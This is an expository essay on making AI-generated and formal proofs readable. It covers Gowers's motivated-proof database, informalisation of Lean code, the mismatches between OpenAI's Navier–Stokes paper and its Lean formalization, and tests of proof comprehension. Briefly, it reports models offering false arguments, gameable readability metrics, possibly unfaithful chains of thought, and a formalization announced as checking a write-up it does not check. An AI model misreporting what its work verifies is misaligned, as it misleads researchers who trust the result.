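Proofs of routine problems contain few ideas whose origin needs explaining. In *Creating a database of motivated proofs*, a post on his blog dated 22 September 2025, Gowers extends the approach to harder problems. He sees several difficulties with simply asking mathematicians how they found their proofs. People forget where an idea came from within seconds of having it, and an idea that seems obvious to one person may not seem so to another. Contributors would also mean different things by "motivated", and their accounts might reveal more about themselves than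 about what made it possible to find the proof.

His alternative is the structured motivated proof, which someone builds as if playing a game with fixed rules. Each move takes the player from one proof-discovery state to another. Such a state is a more formal version of a mathematician's situation halfway through a problem. It contains the questions asked so far, the results proved and the logical links between them. For example, one question may be a special case of another, or a positive answer to one may give a counterexample to another. The player focuses on one question at a time, usually one with hypotheses and a target, as in the 2013 program.

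Ordinary logical steps are safe to allow. Gowers restricts some other moves that are essential in mathematics but could easily introduce an idea without showing where it came from.

One is quoting a known result, which the player may do only if the result is obvious in the context. As a rule of thumb, Gowers counts a result as obvious if it is among the first things ChatGPT suggests in reply to a prompt that doesn't give the answer away. For example, suppose that f(x) = exp(p(x)), where p is a polynomial, and we want some z with f(z) = 1. Since f is continuous, most mathematicians will think of the intermediate value theorem, which states that a continuous function takes every value between any two of its values. When Gowers asked ChatGPT about this example without mentioning that f was continuous, the theorem was its second suggestion.

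Another is choosing an object. To prove in Lean that something exists, the user normally types in an example. Gowers allows this only if the object already appears in the proof state or is extreme, such as the smallest, largest or simplest of its kind. Otherwise the player must use a metavariable, list the properties that would help, and hope that finding an object with those properties is easier than the original problem. Pólya treated the factors cₖ in Carleman's inequality the same way.

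Gowers's group has also used the method on a much better example of an unexplained step, in Georg Cantor's theorem about infinite sets. The theorem states that if a function f assigns a subset of X to each element of X, it misses at least one subset. The usual proof begins with the set of all x that are not in f(x), without explaining how anyone would think of it. Suppose instead that Y is an unknown subset that f misses. We want f(y) = Y to lead to a contradiction for every y in X. If f(y) = Y, then every element of X is either in both sets or in neither. To contradict this, we need an element that is in exactly one of them, and the only element we have mentioned is y. So we want y to be in Y exactly when it is not in f(y). Since this must hold for every y, Y has to be the set of all y that are not in f(y), which is the set from the usual proof.

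The player may also replace the question with a more general or more specific one. For example, the player may drop a hypothesis if it is unclear why it helps. If the result still holds, the hypothesis was a distraction, and otherwise the counterexample may show what the hypothesis is for. But the change has to be purely logical. The player may drop the condition that f is twice differentiable, but may not replace it with "f is upper semicontinuous", a more technical condition that nothing in the problem suggests. Special cases have to be obvious choices too.

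To enforce all this, the group is building an interface in which the user cannot type in any mathematics, but can select expressions on the screen, click buttons, choose from short menus, and accept or reject obvious suggestions. Someone who wants min{η, θ} has to make moves until it appears. Gowers calls this "our proxy for showing where the idea of using x came from". In the prototype he described in 2025, a language model carries out the moves. The prototype does not check the proof formally, so the user has to catch the model's mistakes. The group hopes to build another version that runs Lean in the background.

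### When is a known theorem an obvious one?

Quoting theorems is the hardest move to restrict. *What library reasoning is acceptable in a motivated proof?* (Gowers, 2022) uses the example of the Baire category theorem, which can show that a single object has infinitely many properties at once. A proof could quote the theorem for no apparent reason, and it would turn out to be just what was needed. Or the proof could make a series of harmless deductions with no apparent aim until the theorem's conditions happened to be met. Neither proof would show where the idea of using the theorem came from, although every step in the second looks natural.

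A motivated use of the Baire category theorem might start when we want one x that works for every n, but can only find a separate x for each n. An experienced mathematician knows that we can sometimes close this gap by showing that, for each n, almost every x works, and that the theorem makes one sense of "almost every" precise. Gowers thinks this would convince an undergraduate who asked where the idea came from. But he struggled to turn it into a rule, because the reason for trying to show that almost every x works comes from mathematical experience, not from anything visible in the formulas.

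His tentative criterion is that the player must state an aim, such as producing a match for a certain term, and let the system search for results that achieve it. If the search finds two or three, he suggests the system number them at random without revealing them. Otherwise the player could pick the right one from private knowledge, and the proof would not show why it was chosen. He accepts that motivating every move in advance may be unrealistic, so the rules may have to allow a little trial and error.

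The ChatGPT rule of 2025 is easier to apply, but its results depend on which model is used. A model's first suggestions depend on how much mathematics it has learned, and they improve with every version. A step that counts as a rabbit with one model could count as obvious with a stronger one, even though human readers would find it no easier to follow. Gowers expects that a model may occasionally make a highly non-obvious suggestion that works, and he plans to pay moderators to check the entries. If models keep improving, the moderators may have to do this often. Using one fixed, fairly weak model would help, for the same reason that a small verifier helps in a prover–verifier game.

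### The database and its progress

The group wants the database mainly as training data. Its money comes from the AI for Math Fund of Renaissance Philanthropies and the trading firm XTX Markets. The fund launched with $9 million, and the group's proposal was one of 29 it accepted. Gowers set a target of about 1,000 entries within two years, by September 2027, which he called quite ambitious. The public will supply the proofs, and he suggests prizes for explaining how someone could think of steps that look particularly magical. One candidate is the use of polynomials to solve the cap-set problem. The idea goes back to an earlier paper, where it simply appears in the statement of the first lemma.

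In September 2025 the prototype handled only one question at a time, so users could not yet generalise or specialise. It also displayed formulas as images, which made it hard to select part of one. Gowers hoped to have the interface ready by the end of the year. On 31 March 2026 he gave a live demonstration in Cambridge of a working version, built mainly by Anand Tadipatri, a member of his group. He described it as very preliminary and said that it still lacked many necessary features. No post title on *Gowers's Weblog* up to mid-August 2026 announces that the platform is open. The group does not appear to have said how many entries, if any, it has collected.

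Proofs the group has written by hand suggest that progress will be slow. One shows that a network of nine points cannot have exactly three links at every point. The usual argument takes a line or two. The links would have 9 × 3 = 27 ends, but every link has two ends, so the total must be even. The motivated version takes 94 numbered steps, since it also has to generate the idea of counting the ends and checking whether the total is odd or even. There may be shorter routes, but a reader who only wants to know why the result is true would be much better off with the usual proof.

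### What models did without the database

Gowers wanted the database because he thought that models trained on ordinary papers learn to guess an object and then check whether it works. He wrote that when a problem is too hard, the model often imitates a paper by presenting an object without explaining where it came from, then giving a false argument that it works. He expected these models to plateau, doing well on questions that an expert would find fairly straightforward but struggling with research problems. He thought much the same applied to systems that rely on reinforcement learning, though he warned that his view could change because the field was moving so fast.

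Less than eight months later, evidence against the prediction appeared on Gowers's own weblog. The Decoder's *Fields Medalist says ChatGPT 5.5 Pro delivered "PhD-level" math research* describes what happened when he gave the model open problems about sets of sums in May 2026. In about 17 minutes, the model replaced an exponential bound with a quadratic one, the best possible, by swapping one component of the original proof for a more efficient one that is well known in combinatorics. On a harder version of the problem, it improved an exponential bound by Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, to a polynomial one. Rajagopal said that the key idea was, as far as he could tell, "completely original". Gowers said that he had contributed no mathematics himself and compared the result to a reasonable chapter of a PhD thesis.

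The ten results that OpenAI published in August went well beyond that. Goldberg (2026), a theoretical computer scientist at Oxford, writes in *Mathematics and AI* that she did not believe models could solve major problems until she saw it happen at the end of July. By September, she says, a single prompt was sometimes enough to solve difficult problems, including some she had tried without success. So the prediction that models would struggle with research problems was wrong.

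Even so, his description of how models work may be partly right. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, suggests that models still tend to try many ideas until one succeeds, while people are better at digging into a problem until the solution becomes clear. He notes that experts are often amazed by an AI solution at first, then decide that the approach was not very novel and that a small hint would have led a human expert to it. He admits that this is not scientific evidence. If he is right, guessing and checking took models much further than he had expected, because they can draw on so much mathematics and make so many failed attempts.

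In September Gowers conceded that "one of the main motivations for our work has disappeared", because language models can clearly prove interesting theorems without the group's insights. He described this as swallowing the bitter lesson, computer scientist Richard Sutton's term for the finding that general methods with a lot of computing power tend to beat those built on human insight. Gowers still thinks it is valuable to understand how people find proofs.

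The successes of 2026 have, if anything, strengthened the separate case for the database as a way to get readable proofs, because mathematicians now have correct proofs that they cannot learn from. But nobody has shown that a model trained on structured motivated proofs would explain its results better, and testing this would require a database large enough to train on. The interface could be useful sooner, as a test of which steps in a proof need an explanation. A model that has already found a proof could try to rebuild it in the interface without typing anything in, and the places where it got stuck would be good candidates.

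### Can the rules be written down?

Zhangir Azerbayev, who has trained language models for mathematics, objects that human proof-finding may not reduce to readable rules. The 2013 program offers some support for this, even though it tackled only routine problems. Ganesalingam and Gowers made it reason forwards from the hypotheses before working backwards from the target, which suited metric spaces but went wrong on an easy problem about groups. The program had to show that the product xy belongs to a certain set, and nothing stopped it from first deducing facts about the inverse of x, which no mathematician would care about at that point. Ganesalingam and Gowers proposed ways to patch the rule, but they also call their rules for substituting equal quantities temporary, and say they need to understand better what makes a mathematician try a proof by contradiction. The group's later attempts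 to motivate some standard theorems by hand are still incomplete.

The objection is a smaller problem for structured motivated proofs than for an automatic prover. An automatic prover needs a rule for choosing every move, while the interface only needs rules for which moves are allowed. The user chooses among them and does not have to explain the choice. A model trained on the finished proofs would then have to learn from examples how to choose, as language models do anyway. However, the database does not explain to its readers how to choose moves, which is part of the skill of finding proofs.

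### A plausible route and the actual one

People who enter a proof in the database will usually know it already, so they can steer towards it, and readers won't see the sensible alternatives they ignored. If there were three natural moves at each of 20 steps, there would be about 3.5 billion possible routes, and the finished proof would show only one. So even if every move is natural, the proof might still have been extremely hard to find. Hiding the names of theorems only partly prevents this steering, because a user who knows the proof also knows which aims to state.

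A structured motivated proof is therefore a reconstruction showing that one could reach the result by reasonable steps, which is all that Morris's definition requires. Ganesalingam and Gowers, by contrast, insisted that the 2013 program's write-ups report its steps in the order it took them, so if it had found a short argument after a long search, it would have had to print the search as well.

A language model's chain of thought is the closest thing to a record of where its ideas came from. The chain of thought for the unit distance conjecture accounts for the main idea but leaves at least one odd choice almost unexplained. Even a fuller one might not be an accurate record, since Yu and colleagues found that the reasoning small models write out often contributes little to their answers.

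For a student who wants to learn how to find proofs, a reconstruction is usually better than a full record of the work. The full record behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof would be unreadable and would probably contain little worth imitating. But only a record could help settle whether OpenAI's agents drew on Buckmaster and Alpöge's approach, because a reconstruction could make that approach look like the natural thing to try wherever the agents got it.

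## Can a hard or machine-checked proof be rewritten for readers?

Gowers's interface controls every move of a proof from the start, so it doesn't help with proofs that AI systems have already finished, such as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. To make those readable, someone has to clarify the finished text without changing what it proves.

The number of finished formal proofs is growing fast, largely because of autoformalisation, the machine translation of mathematical prose into formal proofs. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that AI agents at Anthropic formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing about 13 million lines of code. Anthropic announced the result in September 2026, and by November the same job took 30 hours. Cosme Llópez (2026) notes in *A Software Infrastructure Proposal for Mathematical Research with AI Agents* that formalising used to take years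 of expert work and now mostly takes computing power. Understanding what a formal proof has established has not become easier at the same rate.

### From Lean to prose

Informalisation turns a formal proof into ordinary mathematical writing. A Lean proof usually consists of commands called tactics, each of which changes the goal (what remains to be proved). The file doesn't show these changes, so a reader has to run Lean to see the goal at each point. A single tactic may do a page of algebra or only fill in a detail that a published proof would normally leave out.

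Patrick Massot and Kyle Miller, two mathematicians who work on Lean, wrote a program that translates formal proofs into ordinary mathematical language by fixed rules, without a language model. It produces a web page with a short version of the proof, and readers can click on a step to see a fuller justification. For the theorem about the intersection of two open sets, the short version might state only that the radius min{η, θ} works, and a reader could open that step to see why.

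Expandable proofs let readers choose how much detail to see, while a printed proof gives everyone the same amount, which is too much for some and too little for others. The blog readers who complained about the long explanation of min{η, θ} could have left it closed. Researchers have also tested a related system of explorable proofs with readers. But the outline comes from the Lean proof. If that proof introduces min{η, θ} without a reason, expanding the steps won't show where it came from. If an AI system has split its argument into thousands of lemmas in no helpful order, opening and closing them won't reveal the main idea.

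Given the Lean code and the goal after each step, a language model can merge ten tactics into one sentence, leave out routine work and compare the argument with familiar ones. But it can also make claims that the code doesn't support.

People already use models to explain machine-checked proofs. The committee examining OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof eventually released the Lean code but withheld the written proof. According to the blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, other groups had AI agents writing explanations from the code within hours. The post is scathing about OpenAI and argues that the code establishes only a weak kind of existence, which the official description of the prize problem excludes. If that is right, a good explanation of the code has to include this limitation. A model that relied on OpenAI's press release for context would probably get this wrong, even if it described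 every lemma correctly.

### Shorter formal proofs

Another approach is to shorten the formal proof itself. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to do this for Lean proofs without human-written examples. The model proposes a shorter version, Lean checks that it still proves the theorem, and training favours the versions that pass. In use, the model shortens its own output repeatedly. It cut the length of AI-written proofs by 87% on miniF2F, a set of mostly school-level contest problems, by 57% on a set of Putnam problems, and by 49% on another system's proofs for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The shorter proofs also ran faster in Lean and made better training data for models that write proofs.

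Some of the text that disappeared was presumably waste, such as facts that a proof establishes and never uses. But using a more powerful tactic or a library theorem can also shorten a Lean proof. For example, a readable proof of 2ab ≤ a² + b² starts from the fact that (a − b)² is at least 0, expands the square to a² − 2ab + b², and moves 2ab to the other side. Lean also accepts a much shorter proof that just names the mathlib theorem stating the inequality, `two_mul_le_add_sq`, but this proof omits the square that explains the result.

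In the earlier *ImProver* (2024), Ahuja, Avigad and colleagues prompted an existing language model to rewrite Lean proofs according to whichever measure the user chose, such as length or readability. They used the proportion of steps that explicitly state an intermediate fact as a measure of readability. They reported improvements in both length and readability for undergraduate, contest and research-level theorems. For the inequality above, however, the two measures favour opposite versions. The readability measure is also easy to exploit, because a model could raise its score by stating facts that nobody needs.

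Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, still thinks size is a good place to start. He proposes measuring a proof's size relative to a shared library, so that standard definitions and theorems add nothing to it. The one-line proof of the inequality is excellent by this measure, and it may well be excellent for a reader who knows the library theorem. But mathlib contains far more theorems than any one reader knows, so a size measure for students would need a much smaller library than one for specialists.

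### Reorganising the argument

Long proofs often need reorganising more than cutting. Tao observes that AI agents write long proofs and rarely find the refactorings that would make them readable. Programmers use "refactoring" to mean reorganising code without changing what it does. In a proof, it might mean moving a repeated calculation into a lemma or introducing a definition that shortens several statements. Letovsky suggests that AI proofs may be hard to follow partly because models don't introduce such definitions.

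The Lean code for Navier–Stokes offers some support for this. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found several closely related versions of the same estimate in the code, and a pressure estimate that the project proves but doesn't appear to use in the main theorem. A person tidying the code would try to merge the related versions and delete the pressure estimate.

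Software can find some of these problems. Lean can report which earlier results each theorem uses, so a program can draw a diagram with an arrow from each lemma to the results that rely on it. Any result with no path to the main theorem can be removed. Human teams often begin a Lean project with a blueprint, an ordinary write-up with such a diagram and a link from each lemma to its formal version.

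A dependency diagram doesn't show which parts of a proof matter, though. A lemma with 500 arrows may be a routine fact about inequalities, while the proof may use its one new idea only once. Someone has to pick out that idea and write an overview around it. Nine mathematicians did this for the unit distance conjecture.

Lean can verify a proof that still needs to be rewritten for readers. In August, Buckmaster and Alpöge used Lean to verify their proof about the Euler equations, which are closely related to Navier–Stokes. *OpenAI's breakthrough solution for the elusive Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Buckmaster called the text language models had written for the proof "the most horrendous" he had seen and meant to rewrite it. He knew which ideas to bring out, but it isn't clear that anyone could do the same for OpenAI's manuscript.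 NPR reports that OpenAI has set up an independent group of mathematicians to help review and disseminate its results. The group has hundreds of results to cover, so it will have to decide which proofs are worth rewriting.

### The Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code

Checking a proof in Lean also verifies a readable version only if both contain the same argument. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced "both a writeup of the proof and a formalization in Lean", but on 6 October Bastounis and colleagues showed that the Lean code does not check the write-up.

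They begin with a toy example. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, because it equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave ChatGPT a false proof of this and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The false proof used the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 instead of 1 at x = 0. ChatGPT used the correct factorisation instead and returned a valid Lean proof, but the written proof was still wrong.

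This happens because the task only requires the AI system to produce Lean code that proves a given formal statement. The system also gets a written proof as a guide, and it revises its code until Lean accepts it. It has to depart from the written proof if that proof contains a mistake, and it can use a different argument if the proof is correct but awkward to formalise.

Bastounis and colleagues describe two mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof, and the simpler one is in Lemma 8.6. The lemma concerns a function F on a torus, which is a square with its opposite edges joined, and a function φ obtained from F by undoing a certain kind of derivative. In the paper, controlling m derivatives of φ requires controlling m + 4 derivatives of F, but the closest theorem in the Lean code requires m + 5.

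Both arguments split F into waves. If we control m + 4 derivatives of F, waves of frequency k shrink at least as fast as 1/kᵐ⁺⁴. Taking m derivatives of φ multiplies each wave by up to about kᵐ, and undoing the original derivative can multiply it by another k. This leaves terms of about 1/k³, which have a finite sum in two dimensions. The Lean proof uses one more derivative of F and adds up terms of about 1/k⁴. The paper's lemma is stronger because it assumes less, but Lean has not checked it.

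The second mismatch is in a proof that two solutions must be identical. The paper bounds a term involving the pressure using a number B, which measures how large the difference between the two velocities is. The Lean bound also involves A, which measures how steeply that difference varies. Another inequality in the paper bounds B in terms of A, but recovering the paper's bound from the Lean one would require bounding A in terms of B. The paper cites a theorem about operators called Riesz transforms, while the Lean proof instead uses an inequality that brings in an extra derivative, and with it A. The Lean result is better in one respect, because it holds at every moment rather than almost every moment.

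OpenAI has confirmed the discrepancy, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*. OpenAI told Hindustan Times that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, but he and his co-authors make no claim about whether the written proof is correct.

"Two distinct proofs" may exaggerate the difference, because two mismatches do not show that the paper and the code follow different strategies. People who formalise proofs by hand also change steps that are awkward in Lean, and a reader who wants the main idea won't care about one extra derivative. Even so, mathematicians who trust the theorem because the Lean code compiled can't trust the paper's individual lemmas on that basis, and those lemmas are what other researchers would want to reuse.

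Deutschlandfunk Nova reports that the team found the mismatch only after two weeks of detailed checking. Bastounis and colleagues also print two exchanges in which ChatGPT identified the mismatches in a little over three minutes each. Their prompts named the passage and stated the suspicion, so the exchanges don't show that a model would find such problems unaided. The exchanges suggest a quick first pass in which a model compares each lemma with its formal version and a person examines whatever it reports.

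No program could carry out this comparison reliably for every text. Bastounis and colleagues argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, even harder than the halting problem, which is deciding whether any given program will eventually stop. That result is about all possible texts, so it doesn't prevent a careful reader from comparing one paper with one Lean project.

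### Translating back and comparing

One way to check an informalised proof is to translate it back into formal language and compare the result with the original. *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) describes a system that does this for certificates from financial compliance rather than Lean proofs. These certificates are short formal records showing that a process can or cannot reach certain states. One neural network turns a certificate into English, a second reconstructs the certificate from the English alone, and an ordinary program compares the reconstruction with the original.

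The program computes two scores. Soundness is the proportion of facts in the reconstructed certificate that were also in the original, and completeness is the proportion of the original facts that the reconstruction recovers. If a certificate contains five facts and the reconstruction contains three of them and nothing else, soundness is 3/3 and completeness is 3/5. If the explanation also mentions an invented fact and the second network includes it in the reconstruction, soundness drops to 3/4.

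On 420 test certificates, the system reached 90.0% soundness, compared with 76.1% for the best of 16 pairings of large language models. However, it did so by trying several ways of generating each type of explanation and using the comparison program to choose among them. The best single way scored 61.7%. The 90.0% therefore comes partly from selecting explanations that pass the test, which is reasonable in a product but makes the test a less independent measure of quality.

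Rodriguez and colleagues call 90.0% a lower bound, because the second network fails to reconstruct the certificate from 3.6% of faithful explanations. But the network could also guess the right fact from a garbled sentence, which would make the figure too high. A text can also pass without being readable, since the network could reconstruct the certificate from a full copy of it.

A proof would be harder to check this way. A compliance certificate contains a definite list of facts that a program can compare, and even there Rodriguez and colleagues think the English partly loses the order of long sequences. In a proof, the order of the steps and the reasons for them are most of the content. Two Lean proofs can use the same idea even if every line differs, or share most of their lemmas and differ in the one that matters. Kim and Lee's test of their trained translator could not detect such differences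 because it compares only final answers.

The polynomial example shows how a mistake could go undetected. Suppose a model rewrites a correct Lean proof as prose but gets the factorisation wrong. If a second model silently corrects the mistake while translating the prose back into Lean, the new proof will match the original even though the prose is false. A weaker second model might work better because it would correct fewer mistakes, but it might also reject good explanations that skip an easy step. Researchers could test the check by planting errors in correct explanations and counting how many it catches.

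Bastounis and colleagues consider back-translation as hard as the original problem, because we still have to show that both translations preserve the argument. This is true if we want a guarantee, but back-translation can still filter out invented facts, as Rodriguez and colleagues' system does for simple certificates.

### Are some proofs impossible to explain?

All these methods assume that a readable version of the proof exists. Gamburd distinguishes proofs that nobody has read from proofs that nobody could read. He puts the Navier–Stokes manuscript in the first group, but expects AI systems to soon produce proofs too alien, tangled and full of separate cases for anyone to understand in a lifetime.

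Logic gives this idea some support. Whatever formula we use to calculate a limit on proof length from the length of a statement, some provable statements have only longer proofs. Suppose a formula did work for a set of axioms that prove nothing false. We could then solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program stops. If a program stops, a record of its run proves it, so the statement "this program stops" would have a proof within the limit. We could check every text up to that length, and if none were a proof, we would know that the program runs for ever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can decide this for all programs, so no such formula exists.

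The argument doesn't produce a theorem that anyone cares about, since most of the theorems it covers are about whether arbitrary programs stop. A more natural candidate is a 2016 result by Heule, Kullmann and Marek. They proved by computer that the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour, but that the numbers from 1 to 7,825 can't. The proof took up about 200 terabytes. There may be no better explanation for why this becomes impossible at 7,825 than that every colouring fails.

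Length alone is poor evidence that a proof has no good explanation. At ten seconds a line, a full-time reader would need about 18 years for the 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, yet number theorists had understood the proof for decades before anyone formalised all of it. Haken made a similar point about the four colour theorem in 1978. Gamburd quotes him as saying the computer could print the formal proof on perhaps 30,000 pages, "but who wanted to see it?" People wanted the demonstration, which explains the strategy and leaves the cases to the machine.

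The classification of the finite simple groups falls in between. Quanta Magazine says that no human had fully understood its proof when the company Axiom Math formalised it in autumn 2026. Axiom found 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 of the published papers. But specialists share the work of understanding the proof, and a group can follow an argument that no member could follow alone.

Letovsky suggests that an unreadable proof may have equivalent versions that are easier to understand, which nobody has looked for yet. The argument from the halting problem shows that a short version won't always exist. But there is some reason for optimism about current AI proofs, because the models learned from human mathematics and still use its theories. People have already explained the unit distance proof and Buckmaster's AI-assisted work. These may be favourable cases, since experts choose to rewrite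 proofs that interest them and that they expect to understand.

The number theorist Peter Sarnak, whom Gamburd also quotes, has proposed a test for AI provers. He would give one no access to existing mathematics and ask it to settle the Ramanujan conjecture, a famous statement whose proof relied on deep modern theories. He expects it to fail, because mathematicians need such theories to find proofs as well as to communicate them. If it succeeded, we would know that an important statement was true without understanding why.

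Failing to find a readable version of a proof doesn't prove that none exists. In principle, a computer could show that a formal proof is the shortest possible by trying every shorter text, but there are too many to try: with an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ texts of 100 characters. The result would also hold only for the library used, since a new definition can make a long proof short.

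## How can a reader's understanding of a proof be tested?

People who rewrite a proof for readers have to give it to somebody who doesn't know the proof and find out what that person can do afterwards. They can't judge it by rereading it themselves, because they already know what it is supposed to convey. Researchers in mathematics education were developing such tests well before language models could write proofs, mostly for undergraduates reading short arguments.

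### Proof comprehension tests

A proof comprehension test is a set of questions about a proof the reader has just studied. Mejía-Ramos, Fuller and colleagues (2012), in *An assessment model for proof comprehension in undergraduate mathematics*, proposed a model for writing such questions. They built on an earlier model for school geometry and argued that understanding a university-level proof also involves grasping its main ideas, parts, method and relation to examples. *Proof comprehension questions* (2021), a University of Edinburgh blog post about using the model in a course, lists the model's seven aspects.

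Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is short enough to illustrate all of them. Take any finite list of primes p₁, ..., pₙ and let N = p₁ × ... × pₙ + 1. Since N is greater than 1, some prime q divides it. Dividing N by any prime on the list leaves remainder 1, so q is not on the list. Therefore no finite list contains every prime.

| Aspect | Sample question | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
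| Meaning of terms and statements | What does it mean to say that there are infinitely many primes? | No finite list contains them all. |
| Logical status of statements | Does the proof assume that the list contains every prime? | No, it can be any finite list of primes. |
| Justification of claims | Why can't q be on the list? | q divides N exactly, but every prime on the list leaves remainder 1. |
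| Summary | What is the idea, without symbols? | From any list of primes we can build a number that none of them divides, so its prime factors are new. |
| Modular structure | What are the main parts, and what does each one do? | The first builds N and finds a prime factor. The second shows that this factor is missing from the list. |
| Transfer | How would you adapt the proof to primes that leave remainder 3 on division by 4? | List such primes and use 4p₁...pₙ − 1, which has a prime factor of the same kind that is not on the list. |
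| Examples | What happens if the list is 3, 5? | N is 16, so the new prime is 2. |

The first three aspects concern individual statements, and the other four concern the proof as a whole. The last question in the table identifies readers who think that N itself must be prime.

Students can sometimes answer such questions by matching symbols. To prevent this, Mejía-Ramos, Fuller and colleagues suggest replacing a choice made in the proof with a bad one and asking the student why the proof would fail. In Euclid's proof, for example, we could ask why adding 2 to the product instead of 1 would not work. For the list 2, 3 this gives 8, whose only prime factor, 2, is already on the list.

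The seven aspects leave out most of what makes a proof motivated. The mathematicians the researchers consulted mentioned two more kinds of understanding that the education literature had not discussed: seeing where a proof stops being routine, and seeing why the obvious approach fails. In Euclid's proof, the choice of N is the step that isn't routine. The obvious approach is to look for a rule that produces the next prime, and it fails because the primes follow no convenient pattern. A test for AI proofs should include questions about both, and about how someone might have thought of a given step, as Morris's definition suggests.

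Good questions take a long time to develop. Mejía-Ramos, Weber and de la Torre ran a project to produce multiple-choice tests for three proofs. According to Grantome, a database of research grants, they first asked a few mathematics students open questions in interviews and used the answers to write the multiple-choice options. They then gave the tests to a large sample, and finally interviewed students again to check whether the multiple-choice and open versions gave the same results. The wrong options therefore reflect mistakes that students make, and the final interviews can show whether students reach the right option for the wrong reason. According to Mejía-Ramos's website, a follow-up project on real analysis ran from 2018 to 2021. At that pace, nobody could validate a test for each of the hundreds of manuscripts that OpenAI released in October.

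*Practical Online Assessment of Mathematical Proof* (Bickerton and Sangwin, 2020) describes a quicker method, which uses a checklist to break a proof down and turns the pieces into questions that a computer can mark. This makes it practical to test many readers, but automatic marking suits questions with a definite answer better than questions about where an idea came from. The questions also need to be hard enough, because if two versions of a proof both bring readers close to full marks, the test can't show which version is better. On the multiple-choice questions in the Edinburgh post, third-year students averaged about 75%.

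A study that compares ways of presenting proofs should report the seven aspects separately instead of adding them into one score. Fuller, Weber and colleagues (2014) found that students who read proofs in a format designed to show their structure were better at picking a good summary but somewhat worse at justifying steps, transferring the method and using examples. Davies (2020) argues in *Comparative Judgment and Proof* that proof comprehension in early undergraduate work is a single dimension, which would justify a total. The two can both be right, because students who are good at one kind of question may usually be good at the others, even if a change in the writing helps with one and hurts another.

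### Finding mistakes

A more direct way to test whether people can check a proof is to ask them whether it is correct, and to record how often they are right and how long they take. Kirchner and colleagues did this with school problems and a 45-second time limit.

The readers have to see faulty proofs as well as correct ones, because otherwise a reader who accepts everything without reading it gets a perfect score. Polished writing can also raise scores on correct proofs, by making readers more trusting without making them better at checking. Suppose readers of a plain version accept 70% of the correct proofs and 30% of the faulty ones, while readers of a polished version accept 90% and 50%. With equal numbers of correct and faulty proofs, both groups are right 70% of the time, but a study that used only correct proofs would report an improvement of 20 percentage points.

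Time and accuracy should be considered together, because readers can go faster by checking less. Readers who reject a proof should also point to the mistake. Otherwise, a reader who wrongly objects to line 3 gets credit for finding the error on line 9.

The planted errors should be definite mistakes, because some mathematicians will excuse a gap in a proof that others consider fatal. "N is prime" would be a good false step to add to Euclid's proof, since it is false for the list 3, 5. Fagan (2019), in *Assessing ITP Students' Validating Ability*, was more systematic in building a multiple-choice test of how well students new to proofs can check them. He surveyed 228 mathematicians and held two focus groups to find out which faults are common in proof writing. He then used an open-ended version to collect plausible wrong answers, and piloted the final format on 187 students.

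Error detection is the right measure for a referee or an overseer, but it says little about explanation.

### Using the proof and remembering it

In a transfer test, the reader has to prove a related result in full, which goes further than the transfer question in a comprehension test. *Explorable Proofs* (Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues, 2026) reports a transfer test of a tool that lets readers try out numbers at each step of a proof, using a Lean version of the proof behind the scenes. Sixteen computer science students studied one pair of theorems with the tool and another pair with an ordinary written proof and a chatbot.

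One of the theorems is that n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1 is always a perfect square. In the proof, the outer factors multiply to p = n² + 3n and the inner ones to n² + 3n + 2, which is p + 2. The whole expression is then p(p + 2) + 1 = (p + 1)². The researchers asked how the theorem could be generalised. One student answered that it would work whenever the pairs differ by a constant and "there's a + 1 in the end". This is wrong. If the four factors go up in steps of 2, starting from 1, their product is 1 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 105, and 106 isn't a square. The inner product now exceeds the outer one by 8, so the number to add is the square of half of 8, which gives 105 + 16 = 121 = 11². The student had noticed the pairing but not why the number added in the original theorem is 1. A question about any single line of the proof could easily have missed this.

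Transfer, which means using a proof's ideas to prove a related result, comes closest to what mathematicians want from a new proof. Fournier-Facio, and separately Kun and Thom, did this outside any formal test when they adapted OpenAI's construction of a non-sofic group. But a strong reader may be able to prove the related result without having read the proof, so the researcher should also give the problem to comparable people who haven't seen the proof and subtract what they manage. If the problem is too hard, nearly everyone fails and the test can't distinguish between versions of the proof.

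Measuring retention requires testing the same readers again after a delay. Kambhamettu and colleagues took the proofs away before asking their questions, but everything happened within an hour, so their results can't show what the students would have known a fortnight later. Two versions of a proof that lead to equal scores on the day may lead to different scores by then. A reader who remembers "multiply them all and add one" can rebuild Euclid's proof, but one who memorised its sentences probably can't after forgetting a few. Hanna and Mason, whom Inglis and Aberdein (2014) cite in *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, proposed studying what makes a proof memorable as a way to investigate qualities that are harder to define.

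Delayed tests have practical problems. Answering a question helps people remember the answer, so the delayed test needs new questions that are as hard as the first ones. Some readers won't come back, and those who do may be the ones who enjoyed the proof. If more readers drop out after reading one version than another, comparing the versions is no longer fair.

### Comparative judgement

Some qualities are hard to mark against a scheme but easy to compare. People are more consistent when they say which of two rooms is hotter than when they estimate a temperature. Comparative judgement uses this by showing judges many pairs and asking only which item in each pair is better. A statistical model, usually the Bradley–Terry model, turns the decisions into scores. It gives each item i a number βᵢ and assumes that

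P(i beats j) = exp(βᵢ)/(exp(βᵢ) + exp(βⱼ)).

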